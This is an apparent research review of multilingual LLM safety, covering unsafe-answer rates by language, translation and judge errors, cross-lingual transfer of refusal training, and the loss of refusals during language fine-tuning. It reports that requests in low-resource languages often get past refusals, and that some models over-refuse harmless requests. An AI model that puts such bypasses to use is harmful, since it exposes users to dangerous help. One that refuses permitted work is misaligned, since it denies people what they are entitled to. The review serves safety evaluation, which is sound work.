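Grok's configurations answered unsafely more often in English (22.0% of the time) than in Javanese (15.4%), Swahili (14.7%) or Bengali (12.3%). Most of the difference comes from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which were unsafe 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions were unsafe 10.0% of the time in English and 6.8% in Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the earlier studies.

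Grok might have looked safer in Javanese only because it understood less. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini search Grok's answers for signs of misunderstanding and found them in 2.2% of cases overall and about 4% in Javanese. Excluding those answers raised the Javanese rate to 16.1%, still about six points below English. The check was lenient because it counted any answer that engaged with the content at all as understood, even if Grok had misread the question.

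They repeated the analysis on XSafety, another multilingual set of requests, which was machine-translated. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations in that group. So the pattern is not specific to MultiJail, although which models show it depends partly on the requests.

Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. The requests originated in English and may work best in that language, but the researchers think this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Grok is almost certainly more competent in English than in Javanese, so in these models more competence went with less safety. If a model refuses too little in English, safety data in Javanese would not fix that.

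These results are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones, even though both studies used the same 315 requests. The judges and sampling settings differed, and Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal that leaked some useful detail as unsafe. GPT-4's rates in 2023 work out at about 5.5% across all ten languages, in the middle of the range for the newer, smaller GPT models, but given these differences, that is not evidence that safety failed to improve.

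### Stronger and weaker models in 2026

The choice of model can affect safety much more than the choice of language. *RedVox* (2026), a test of models that take spoken requests, found that the odds of a harmful response were 30 times as high for Voxtral, an open model, as for OpenAI's GPT-realtime2, with everything else held fixed. Language also had an effect, but a smaller one.

Some of the strongest models of mid-2026 show no safety gap between languages on ordinary tests. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), published in July, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in English and across all four of the test's languages. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell furthest, from 0.65 to 0.53. English makes up a quarter of the full set, so Gemini's average in the other three languages was about 0.49.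 A perfect score means the test is too easy to reveal any remaining difference, and results from four languages are weak evidence about Yoruba or Tajik.

The gap is easier to find in small open models, which are also the ones that outside developers can adapt to a new language. Two groups tested Llama-3.1-8B, released by Meta in 2024:

- *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that the model refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish.
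- *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 to 375 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined, or 9.3%.

The model did worse in Turkish than in Bengali, although Turkish has far more text and Shen and colleagues counted it as high-resource. The second test is too small to rank the languages, since each drew five to eight unsafe answers. Even the English result is compatible with a true unsafe-answer rate of up to about 4%.

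*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested open models in European languages and found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B gave unsafe answers no more than 2% of the time, while several others were less safe in lower-resource Slavic languages. But gpt-oss-20B almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that it also refused many harmless requests in every language tested, so part of its low rate of unsafe answers comes from refusing too much.

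### Ten models in 79 languages

Zhang and colleagues' test includes only three low-resource languages. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To measure the effect of language, Migone counted only the requests that a model had answered safely in English, because a model that answers a request unsafely in English will often do so in other languages too. Among the counted requests, the average share that got an unsafe answer in another language ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

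In an invented example of such conditioning, a model gets the same 100 harmful requests in English and in another language. It answers 10 unsafely in English and 30 unsafely in the other language, including 6 that it answers unsafely in both. The raw unsafe rate in the other language is 30%. To condition on English safety, we drop the 10 requests that the model answered unsafely in English. This leaves 90 requests, 24 of which it answered unsafely in the other language, so the conditioned rate is 24/90, or 26.7%.

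Now add a model B that is less safe in both languages.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 10 | 20 |
| Unsafe in the other language | 30 | 35 |
| Unsafe in both | 6 | 18 |
| Raw rate in the other language | 30% | 35% |
| Rate among requests answered safely in English | 24/90 = 26.7% | 17/80 = 21.3% |

Conditioning on safe responses in English makes model B look better, because most of its failures in the other language were also failures in English. The conditioned rate measures how much safety a model loses when the language changes, but someone choosing a chatbot for Hausa speakers would care more about the raw failure rate.

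Migone found that even the conditioned rates do not give a stable ranking. Nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of conditioning that should all estimate the same quantity, even though the models' answers were the same. This can happen when a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If a model answers an English request safely seven times out of ten, the conditioning rule determines whether that request counts as "safe in English". The study is therefore good evidence of a sizeable loss of safety, but it does not reliably show which model loses least.

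Unsafe answers were concentrated in broadly the same language families for all ten models. Text that breaks down in translation follows a similar pattern, so the translations may explain part of the ranking of the families. But the differences between models in how they handled the families remained under every control that Migone applied.

The models may not be recent, because Welo Data (2025), a company that sells multilingual training data, announced what appears to be the same study in November 2025, about a year before the paper was published. The rates are much higher than those Zhang and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different requests and languages, so the difference does not show that models became less safe.

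### Mistranslated requests

Deng and colleagues took more care over translation than most. Native speakers translated the requests and other native speakers checked a sample, with a target pass rate above 97%. But Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 11% had problems: 40 were poor or unintelligible, and another 66 had noticeable problems.

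Translation errors can distort the measured rate of unsafe answers. One English request asks how to start a car without its key, but the Bengali version asks how to warm a car. The judge marked about 57% of the answers to the Bengali version as unsafe, although the question had nothing to do with theft. A mistranslation can also lower the rate if it makes a dangerous request harmless and the judge scores the reply as safe.

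The car request affects one of Zhang and colleagues' main findings. They report that the largest values of τ are concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons, and suggest that models carry physical concepts between languages less well than abstract ones. Among the 100 largest values, theft has the highest average of any category, at 4.0 over 18 entries, but at least eight of those entries are the car request, each in a different language. Without these eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below that for discrimination, their example of an abstract harm. Weapons still rank fairly high, so the suggestion may be partly right, but theft is weak evidence for it.

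Mistranslation explains some extreme cases, but translation quality accounts for only about 1% of the variation in τ. This estimate is less certain for Swahili and Javanese, where Zhang and colleagues relied on automatic quality scores. Native speakers also examined 30 faultless translations with very high τ and found that 12 referred to something foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in it. Localised prompts are meant to avoid this problem.

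GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 original English requests as benign or open to a benign reading. One of these is from a person who wants to stop criminals from using their credit card details. Refusing to help this person is scored as safe.

In two lower-resource languages, Javanese and Swahili, 44% and 34% of the requests outside the anchor set were harder than in English, even after allowing for each language's general difficulty. The other seven languages ranged from 17% to 27%. So a language can have a moderate average rate and still have many individual requests on which safety fails.

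### Incoherent answers

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested several models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The models refused up to 69% of harmful requests in English, but refusal rates fell as low as 0% in Yoruba because the models failed to understand the requests. Poor comprehension also reduced the number of harmful answers, so the rate in Yoruba understated the danger. Even so, GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers 23 percentage points more often in Yoruba than in English, the largest gap of any model tested.

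A model's rate of unsafe responses in Yoruba can rise from one version to the next simply because more of its answers make sense.

Researchers also count incoherent answers differently. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers, 40 refusals and 40 incoherent replies. Deng and colleagues divide by all the answers, which gives a harmful rate of 20%. Zhang and colleagues leave out the incoherent ones, which gives 33%. The choice barely matters in languages the model is fluent in, but it can change the result in its weaker ones.

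### Weak judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 150 low-resource-language cases and got jailbreak success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. These rates differ too much to support any conclusion about a language, so a success rate means little unless the scoring method is reported with it.

Zhang and colleagues' judge was much better, but less reliable in some languages than in others. Two of the researchers regraded 300 of the answers it had graded, with help from native speakers in three languages and Google Translate in the rest. They measured their agreement with the judge using kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese, 0.73 in Bengali and 1.00 in Swahili, but these figures are noisy because the sample had only 30 answers per language. On a larger sample,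 three automated judges agreed with one another least in Javanese.

Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised GPT-4o mini's measured unsafe-response rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. If studies of two languages each used a different one of these judges, this difference alone could look like a gap between the languages.

Models are also less consistent in lower-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues found more requests in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili that a model refused in some of ten runs and answered in others. Many studies collect only one response per request, so they may record a refusal where another run would have produced an answer, or the reverse.

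### Which languages researchers have studied

Both of the main studies here use Bengali, Swahili and Javanese to represent low-resource languages because the second reused the requests from the first. Systematic reviews show that the evidence overall is narrow.

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 papers from June 2021 to June 2025. Their datasets cover 111 languages very unevenly. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. Joshi and colleagues sort languages into six classes by available resources, from 0 (lowest) to 5 (highest). By that scale, 89.7% of the datasets include at least one of the best-resourced languages, but only 20.5% include a language from class 1 and 7.7% include one from class 0, which contains about 2,200 of the roughly 2,500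 languages on the scale. Turkic, Dravidian and Uralic languages each appear in fewer than 11% of the datasets.

Yong and colleagues found that papers tend to cover non-English languages in large groups, with little analysis of any one of them. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, alongside about 30 other languages. Half of the English-only papers did not mention which language they had studied.

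In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 records in a search specifically for work on lower-resource languages. They found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other regions, and argue that translated English tests miss harms rooted in local culture. The three reviews overlap, so their totals can't be added together.

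Large studies such as Migone's fill some of the gaps, but in less depth, since few teams could find native speakers to check every translation and answer in 78 languages. An average over so many languages can also favour the wrong model by masking a low score in one of them. In the test where Vicuna's average hid its score in Bengali, ChatGPT beat Google's PaLM 2 on average, 85.6 to 82.2, but scored only 62.6 in its worst language, against 70.1 for PaLM 2.

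### What finished models cannot show about training order

We can't tell from these tests whether the developers should have done the safety work earlier. Suppose a released model answers 15% of harmful requests unsafely in Javanese and 2% in English. The developer may never have used Javanese safety data, or may have used plenty of it before the model knew enough Javanese to learn from it. Later training could also have weakened safety behaviour the model once had. All three explanations would produce the same test result, but they need different remedies.

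Comparing models from different developers does little to show how the order of training affects safety, because the models also differ in size, training text, safety data and much else. Few developers publish how much safety training they did in each language. In commercial systems, a guard model may also block a request before the language model answers it, so a refusal may not come from the language model's training.

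The statistical model of Zhang and colleagues has the same limit. A high τ for a request in Swahili shows where a failure occurs, but not when in the model's development it arose. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the gap to uneven pretraining text, too little preference data in the affected languages and poor transfer of safety from English. All three causes are plausible, but tests of finished models cannot separate them.

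The results for Grok count against the idea that a model will be safe in a language if it learns that language early and well. Grok was least safe in English, which is surely the language it saw most of in training. But this result concerns how much a developer trains its model to refuse, and it provides little evidence about when that training should start.

Deng and colleagues found that two products already in public use gave unsafe answers more than ten times as often in Bengali as in English. A test in Bengali before release would have revealed this whatever the cause, so developers can make release conditional on such a test without knowing the right training order.

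## Whether safety trained in one language carries over to others

If English safety training carries over to Hausa, a developer may not need Hausa safety data. Researchers study this by choosing the languages of the safety data and testing the model before and after training on it. Experiments since 2024 have found anything from almost no transfer to nearly complete transfer. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how well the models handled the languages and how the researchers counted answers that made no sense.

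### GPT-4's answers, language by language

The best-known evidence against transfer comes from Shen and colleagues. Their published harmful rates exclude irrelevant answers, so the table shows GPT-4's 2023 results converted to outcomes per 100 requests.

| Language | Irrelevant | Harmful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 28 | 27 | 45 |
| Javanese | 21 | 27 | 52 |
| Hausa | 24 | 24 | 52 |
| Māori | 26 | 24 | 50 |
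| Armenian | 18 | 21 | 61 |
| Luo | 25 | 21 | 54 |
| Urdu | 28 | 19 | 53 |
| Kamba | 35 | 18 | 47 |
| Khalkha Mongolian | 28 | 18 | 54 |

In the nine high-resource languages, GPT-4 gave at most two harmful answers per 100 and almost no irrelevant ones.

GPT-4 refused about half the requests in Luo and Kamba, two Kenyan languages in which OpenAI is unlikely to have collected many refusals, so some of its safety behaviour had probably carried over from other languages. Across the nine languages in the group, better understanding did not coincide with fewer harmful answers. Only Armenian had fewer irrelevant answers than Javanese, yet Javanese drew about as many harmful answers as Igbo, which drew the most. Nine languages are too few to establish whether the two are related, however, and some irrelevant answers may come from errors by the small translation model that translated the requests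 into Kamba or Māori and the answers back into English.

### Safety training on Llama 2

To find out where such gaps arise, Shen and colleagues trained the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, which had no safety training, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They machine-translated the collection from English into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Khalkha Mongolian and Urdu). They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reproduce the good answers, then continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward model they had trained on the same translations. In separate runs, they used only English or only Kamba data.

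The table gives harmful rates as a share of relevant answers, averaged from the figures for individual languages.

| Training | English | Other four high-resource | Five low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| Meta's own chat version | 30% | 37% | 57% |
| All ten languages, supervised | 52% | 59% | 71% |
| All ten languages, reinforcement | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| English only, supervised | 43% | 71% | 80% |
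| English only, reinforcement | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Kamba only, supervised | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| Kamba only, reinforcement | 82% | 73% | 81% |

Two of the paper's summaries differ from these averages. The paper reports 81.6% for the low-resource languages after supervised training in English, but the five rates average 79.6%. It also overstates three of the drops in the high-resource languages by three points each.

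Shen and colleagues' figures suggest that safety data in a high-resource language helped hardly any language except its own, although they conclude that it helps high-resource languages and no others. Supervised training in English halved the harmful rate in English, but the rate in the other four high-resource languages fell by only four points on average, and in French it rose from 70% to 76%. Because refusals did not transfer from English even to French, these results cannot show that a shortage of text prevents them from transferring to Igbo.

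Training on Kamba data did not help even in Kamba, where the harmful rate went from 74% to 75% with supervised training and to 78% with reinforcement learning. Either the model knew too little Kamba to learn from the examples, or the machine translations were too poor.

Results also varied widely among the five low-resource languages that make up the average. When the supervised data covered all ten languages, the harmful rate fell by 20 points in Hausa, more than in Chinese, Portuguese or French. It fell by 12 points in Igbo and by one point in Kamba. By this measure, training directly in a low-resource language sometimes worked.

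Reinforcement learning undid part of the gain from supervised training. It could not help in low-resource languages because the reward model's accuracy there was near chance. But the harmful rate also rose in high-resource languages, from 57% to 66% on average, even though the reward model was right 63.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning seems to have worked badly in this experiment whatever the language, so its failure in Hausa or Igbo is weak evidence of a problem specific to low-resource languages.

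### What the equal starting point shows

Shen and colleagues found that the base model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages, so they infer that the gap in harmfulness first appears during alignment. They still trace the gap to pretraining, because it also appeared when they trained on equal amounts of data in every language.

The equal rates do show that the base model was no more inclined to refuse in English than in Igbo. They cannot explain why it later learned to refuse better in English, because a model that refuses almost nothing in any language will look equally unsafe in all of them. It may have learned less in Igbo because it knew less Igbo, because the translated examples were worse, or because the safety data contained no Igbo. The last explanation could apply to Meta's chat version, since Meta did not disclose the languages of its safety data. It cannot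 apply to the ten-language runs, which used equal amounts of data for each language, but the translations in those runs may still have differed in quality.

The equality also depends on excluding irrelevant answers, which were most of the base model's answers. Meta's training looks different when every answer is counted.

| Per 100 requests | High-resource, base | High-resource, Meta's chat version | Low-resource, base | Low-resource, Meta's chat version |
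|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 67 | 9 | 75 | 63 |
| Harmful | 25 | 32 | 20 | 21 |
| Refused | 8 | 58 | 5 | 16 |

Meta's training did not reduce the number of harmful answers in either high-resource or low-resource languages. The harmful rate fell because the model refused far more often, mostly where it had previously given irrelevant answers. By number of harmful answers, the chat version did worse in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, the reverse of the published gap. But most of its replies in Hausa or Urdu still made no sense, so the lower number does not show that the model was safer in low-resource languages. If further language training made those replies relevant and the model kept refusing at the same rate, it would give more than twice as many harmful answers.

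GPT-4's gap, by contrast, survives either way of counting.

### English training that reduced toxic text in other languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, got the opposite result with a different kind of safety training. They studied text continuation, where a pretrained model given the start of a hostile sentence tends to continue it with more hostility. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation in each pair. Then they had each model continue about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, 25 times per prompt, and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. The table gives the average chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

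| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of these models' parameters to save computation. All six models wrote somewhat less fluent text after training.

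The transfer can be traced to 36 of the nearly 200,000 neurons examined in mGPT, which promoted toxic words. Some promoted words with the same meaning in several languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. Manually reducing these neurons' activity cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. English training had also made these neurons less active, so it reduced toxicity in other languages where the model relied on them.

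If this is right, transfer should be strongest in languages that a model represents much as it represents English. Li and colleagues tested this with sentence retrieval, using 200 toxic prompts and their English translations. They measured how often they could use the model's internal representation of a prompt in another language, such as Korean, to find its English translation. Retrieval accuracy correlated with the fall in toxicity at r = 0.73, so it accounts for about half of the variation in that fall between languages. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining.

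This fits the idea that transfer is stronger in languages the model knows better, but sentence retrieval does not measure how well a model writes a language or follows instructions in it. The languages with the highest retrieval accuracy were Romance and Germanic ones such as Spanish and Dutch, which also share a script and much vocabulary with English. Relatedness to English and the amount of training text may each explain part of the correlation.

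All 17 languages were high- or mid-resource, because Perspective API supports no others, so the experiment did not test transfer to languages like Igbo or Kamba. Refusing a request is also harder to transfer than avoiding toxic words, because the model has to recognise a harmful purpose in a request that may contain no offensive word, and then write a refusal. Li and colleagues note that earlier work had found little transfer for refusals.

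### Preference data in several languages

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) measured how much the number of training languages matters. They trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter Cohere model, on about 50,000 preference pairs for general requests, changing the mix of languages but not the total number of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the new model's answers with the original's. The table covers only languages absent from the preference data.

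| Preference data | Method | New model better | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English only | Reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | Reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 35.5% |

Training on English data alone improved the model's performance in other languages a little. Spreading the same number of examples over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese helped much more, but only with reinforcement learning. Performance in English also improved. After reinforcement learning on all 23 of its languages, the model won 53.0% of comparisons in English, compared with 47.5% after English-only training, even though only about 2,000 of the examples were in English.

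These results concern the general quality of answers, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. Aya 23 had also learned all 23 languages in pretraining and instruction tuning, so it could already read and write the languages that were "unseen" in preference training.

Dang and colleagues also had a much better reward model than Shen and colleagues. Its choices matched GPT-4 Turbo's in 87% of comparisons on average across the 23 languages, and in 84% in Turkish. Tests by Gureja and colleagues also suggest that reward models lose only some of their accuracy outside English, at least in well-resourced languages. On safety questions, the ten best models lost about six points on average. GPT-4 Turbo lost three points and a classifier built on Qwen 2 lost almost twelve, while Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gained three. Translating the test with a better system raised overall accuracy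 by one to three points, so translation quality explains part of the apparent weakness.

Native speakers who checked the test in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish often disagreed with its labels at first. In many of these cases, they chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. A developer who hires speakers to judge answers in a new language therefore has to tell them how to weigh helpfulness against harm, or the reward model may learn to prefer harmful answers in that language.

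### Safety examples in 101 languages

Lucas and colleagues cite a 78–89% reduction in harmful answers from *Aya Model*. The Aya team achieved this reduction after pretraining. They started with mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model already pretrained on 101 languages, and fine-tuned it on an instruction-tuning mixture that was 3% safety examples.

The team paired 1,360 harmful requests per language with refusals generated by an early version of Aya, using machine translation for languages that the original collections of requests did not cover. Because each language had its own safety examples, the experiment tests direct training rather than transfer from English.

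Human judges rated about 90% of the English, Arabic and Hindi answers harmful without the safety examples and 4–11% with them. The 78–89% figure covers these three languages, all of which *Aya Model* classes as higher-resourced. The evidence for lower-resource languages comes from GPT-4's grading, which agreed with the human judges on 93% of the answers that both graded. By that measure, harmful answers fell from 71% to about 10% in Scottish Gaelic and from 65% to 10% or less in Zulu.

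Without the safety examples, the model was less harmful in Zulu and Scottish Gaelic than in English because it was less able to give accurate, usable answers in those languages. This supports the premise that competence brings the potential for harm.

The contrast with Kamba in Llama 2 suggests that safety training can work in a lower-resource language if the model learned that language in pretraining. Other differences could also explain the contrast, including the larger model and the closer match between training and test requests, which came partly from the same collection. Adding the safety examples lowered scores on general benchmarks by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Human judges preferred answers from the version trained without these examples 36% of the time, preferred the safer version's answers 28% of the time, and called the rest ties.

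The team added the safety examples while training the model to follow instructions, so this was joint training in a limited sense. They did not try adding the same examples afterwards, so their results don't show whether the timing helped.

### Refusals in newer Llama models

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (June 2026) directly tested English-only refusal training. The researchers took copies of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused harmful requests and used DPO to teach them to refuse again. They varied the languages of the training data and tested each model on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The table gives average unsafe-response rates for the 70-billion-parameter model.

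| Training data | Pairs | Six high-resource languages | Six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| The six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Safety training in English removed most of the unsafe answers in every language, a far larger reduction than Shen and colleagues found in Llama 2. The unsafe answers that remained varied widely, from 0.05% in English to 3% in Czech, 14% in Slovak and 20% in Slovenian. Czech and Slovak differ this much despite being closely related, so similarity between languages does not reliably predict how well refusals carry over.

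The 12-language mix had twelve times as much data as the English one, which may account for some of its advantage. But training on six times as much data, all in high-resource languages, still left about 5% of answers unsafe in the lower-resource group, so data in the tested languages probably mattered too. The models had gone through Meta's original safety training before they lost their refusals, so the English examples may have revived behaviour the models had already learned in several languages. If so, a model without that earlier training would show less transfer.

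English-only training left 3.3% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers unsafe in the lower-resource group, compared with 6.0% after training in all 12 languages. The larger model did worse than the smaller one with English data, which is puzzling if transfer simply follows competence, since the larger model scored much higher on exams in Polish, Czech and Lithuanian. However, English-only training also made the smaller model answer in the wrong language far more often. The share of answers in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovenian speaker may not understand a refusal in English, even though it is safe.

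Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. After safety training only in Latvian, the smaller model's unsafe-response rate was 8% in Latvian and 35% in English. After English-only training, its rate in Latvian was lower, at 6%. For this model, a few thousand examples in a weaker language worked less well than English ones, even for speakers of the weaker language.

Polish, Latvian and the others in the lower-resource group have far more text than Hausa or Igbo. Results are more erratic for languages with less text. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses ordinary DPO, with training requests in several languages, as a baseline for two models with 8 billion parameters each. After this training, Llama 3 gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of MultiJail requests in Bengali, 6.7% in Javanese and 53.3% in Swahili. For Qwen 3, the rates were 15.6%, 23.2% and 94.9%. A shortage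 of text is unlikely to explain why the rates were so much higher in Swahili than in Javanese. A developer who tested only Bengali and Javanese would have missed the high rates in Swahili.

### Where transfer stops

A model seems to need some competence in a language before safety training in that language can help. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has very little competence in Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 safety examples from an English collection into Hausa, had people correct 3,000 of the translations, and trained the model on the resulting data. Gemini then judged the model's answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests.

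| Version | "Refused" harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Helpfulness score | Quality of Hausa in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Supervised, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| DPO added, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| DPO added, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

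The original model had a 100% refusal rate without any Hausa safety training because it could barely write Hausa. Asked how to steal candles from a shop, it produced a garbled description of the shop, and the judge counted the answer as safe. Every version scored 100%, so the experiment cannot show whether training made the model safer. However, supervised training on the corrected examples made the model refuse four times as many harmless requests.

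Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model when to refuse but weakened its Hausa. A simpler explanation is that the DPO versions went back to behaving like the original model. They score nearly the same as the original on every measure, and several of the sample answers are almost word for word the same. The helpfulness scores also call for caution, because Gemini rated a fluent answer as helpful even though it described *dahu*, a millet dish, as an animal welfare organisation.

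Above this minimum, transfer follows competence only loosely. English training transferred best to languages that a model had seen often and represented similarly to English. But refusals transferred to Slovenian less well in the more capable Llama model than in the smaller one, and transfer was much weaker for Swahili than for Javanese. If a model's scores on Hausa exams rise, developers therefore have a reason to expect that English refusals will begin to work in Hausa, but they still have to measure whether this happens. Research on refusal directions, the internal differences between harmful and harmless requests that are linked to refusing, has found similarly uneven transfer. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found that transfer depended on how well aligned the source language was.

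The two experiments with the strongest transfer from English, on toxic text and on refusals in Llama 3.1, included no language below class 3 on Joshi and colleagues' scale. Most of their prompts were also translations or requests that followed the same pattern in every language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) argues that such evidence overstates transfer. It compares literal translations with localised prompts in four low-resource African languages and finds that the shared response to harm breaks down when the harm takes a local form. English safety training may therefore carry over to a Hausa translation of an American request without covering the threats and insults that Hausa speakers use themselves.

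## What teaching a model a new language does to its safety

Developers who adapt a model to a new language often start from a chat version that has already had safety training. For some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, no other version is public. The model's English refusals may carry over to the new language, but the new training can also weaken refusals it already had. If that happens, developers have a reason to include safety data in the language training or to repeat the safety training afterwards.

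### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Training on ordinary Hausa text doesn't reward the model for refusing harmful requests. Because the model uses the same weights for many tasks, changes that help with the new text can undo earlier learning. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

The loss can be large even when the new data have nothing to do with harm, though its size depends heavily on the data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 10,000 English examples, then trained it on 5,000 maths problems. The model then answered 66.0% of harmful requests unsafely, averaged over three test sets. The rate was 46.4% when they trained it on Python code instead, and only 6.2% when they used sentences from film reviews.

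*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on two earlier ideas about why further training can weaken a model's safety. One is that a model tends to revert towards its pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs it, because pretraining used vastly more text than safety training did. The other is that refusals hold within a certain region of weight settings, called a "safety basin", and collapse abruptly at its edge. If the second idea is right, a model could absorb several small updates without visible harm and lose its refusals in the next one.

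To test which examples do the most damage to safety, the researchers trained two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from a general English instruction collection. They chose the examples by gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change the model's weights. The table gives the unsafe-response rates.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
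| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Many of the examples with the largest gradients were questions with very short answers, whereas chat models usually give long answers. Training on these examples also moved the model's output closer to that of the pretrained version, as the first idea predicts. Bach and colleagues found less evidence that the examples push the weights themselves back towards their pretrained values, with only modest correlations in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

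A model learning Hausa makes large errors on most Hausa text, so many of its training examples probably have large gradients. If the English result also holds for new languages, learning a language would be riskier for safety than most other training. Dropping the examples with the largest gradients would then be a poor remedy, since the model may need those examples most to learn the language. The experiment did not involve a new language, so this is only a guess.

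Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, report that fine-tuning can also shift the internal representations on which refusals depend.

### Continued pretraining in a new language

Few studies of continued pretraining measure a model's safety both before and after. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The share of its output that a classifier marked as toxic rose from 0.22% to 5.74% on Chinese prompts, but only from 0.03% to 0.05% on English prompts.

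Much of the rise may have come from the model starting to write Chinese. Before the training, it answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, and afterwards it answered about 84% of them in Chinese. Li and Lee also trained ten other versions, freezing some of the weights or training only small added modules. The versions that wrote more Chinese were nearly always more toxic. The toxicity rate was 0.79% for a version that answered in Chinese 29% of the time and 7.97% for one that did so 91% of the time.

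Llama 2's base model, which had no safety training, answered in Chinese 79% of the time, about as often as the adapted chat model, but its toxicity rate was higher, at 24.8%. Most of the effect of Meta's safety training therefore seems to have survived the language training. This fits the premise that competence brings the potential for harm better than the idea that language training erases safety. However, the toxicity classifier comes from an English test, so its scores for Chinese text are uncertain. Chinese is also among the best-resourced languages, so the result may not hold for lower-resource ones.

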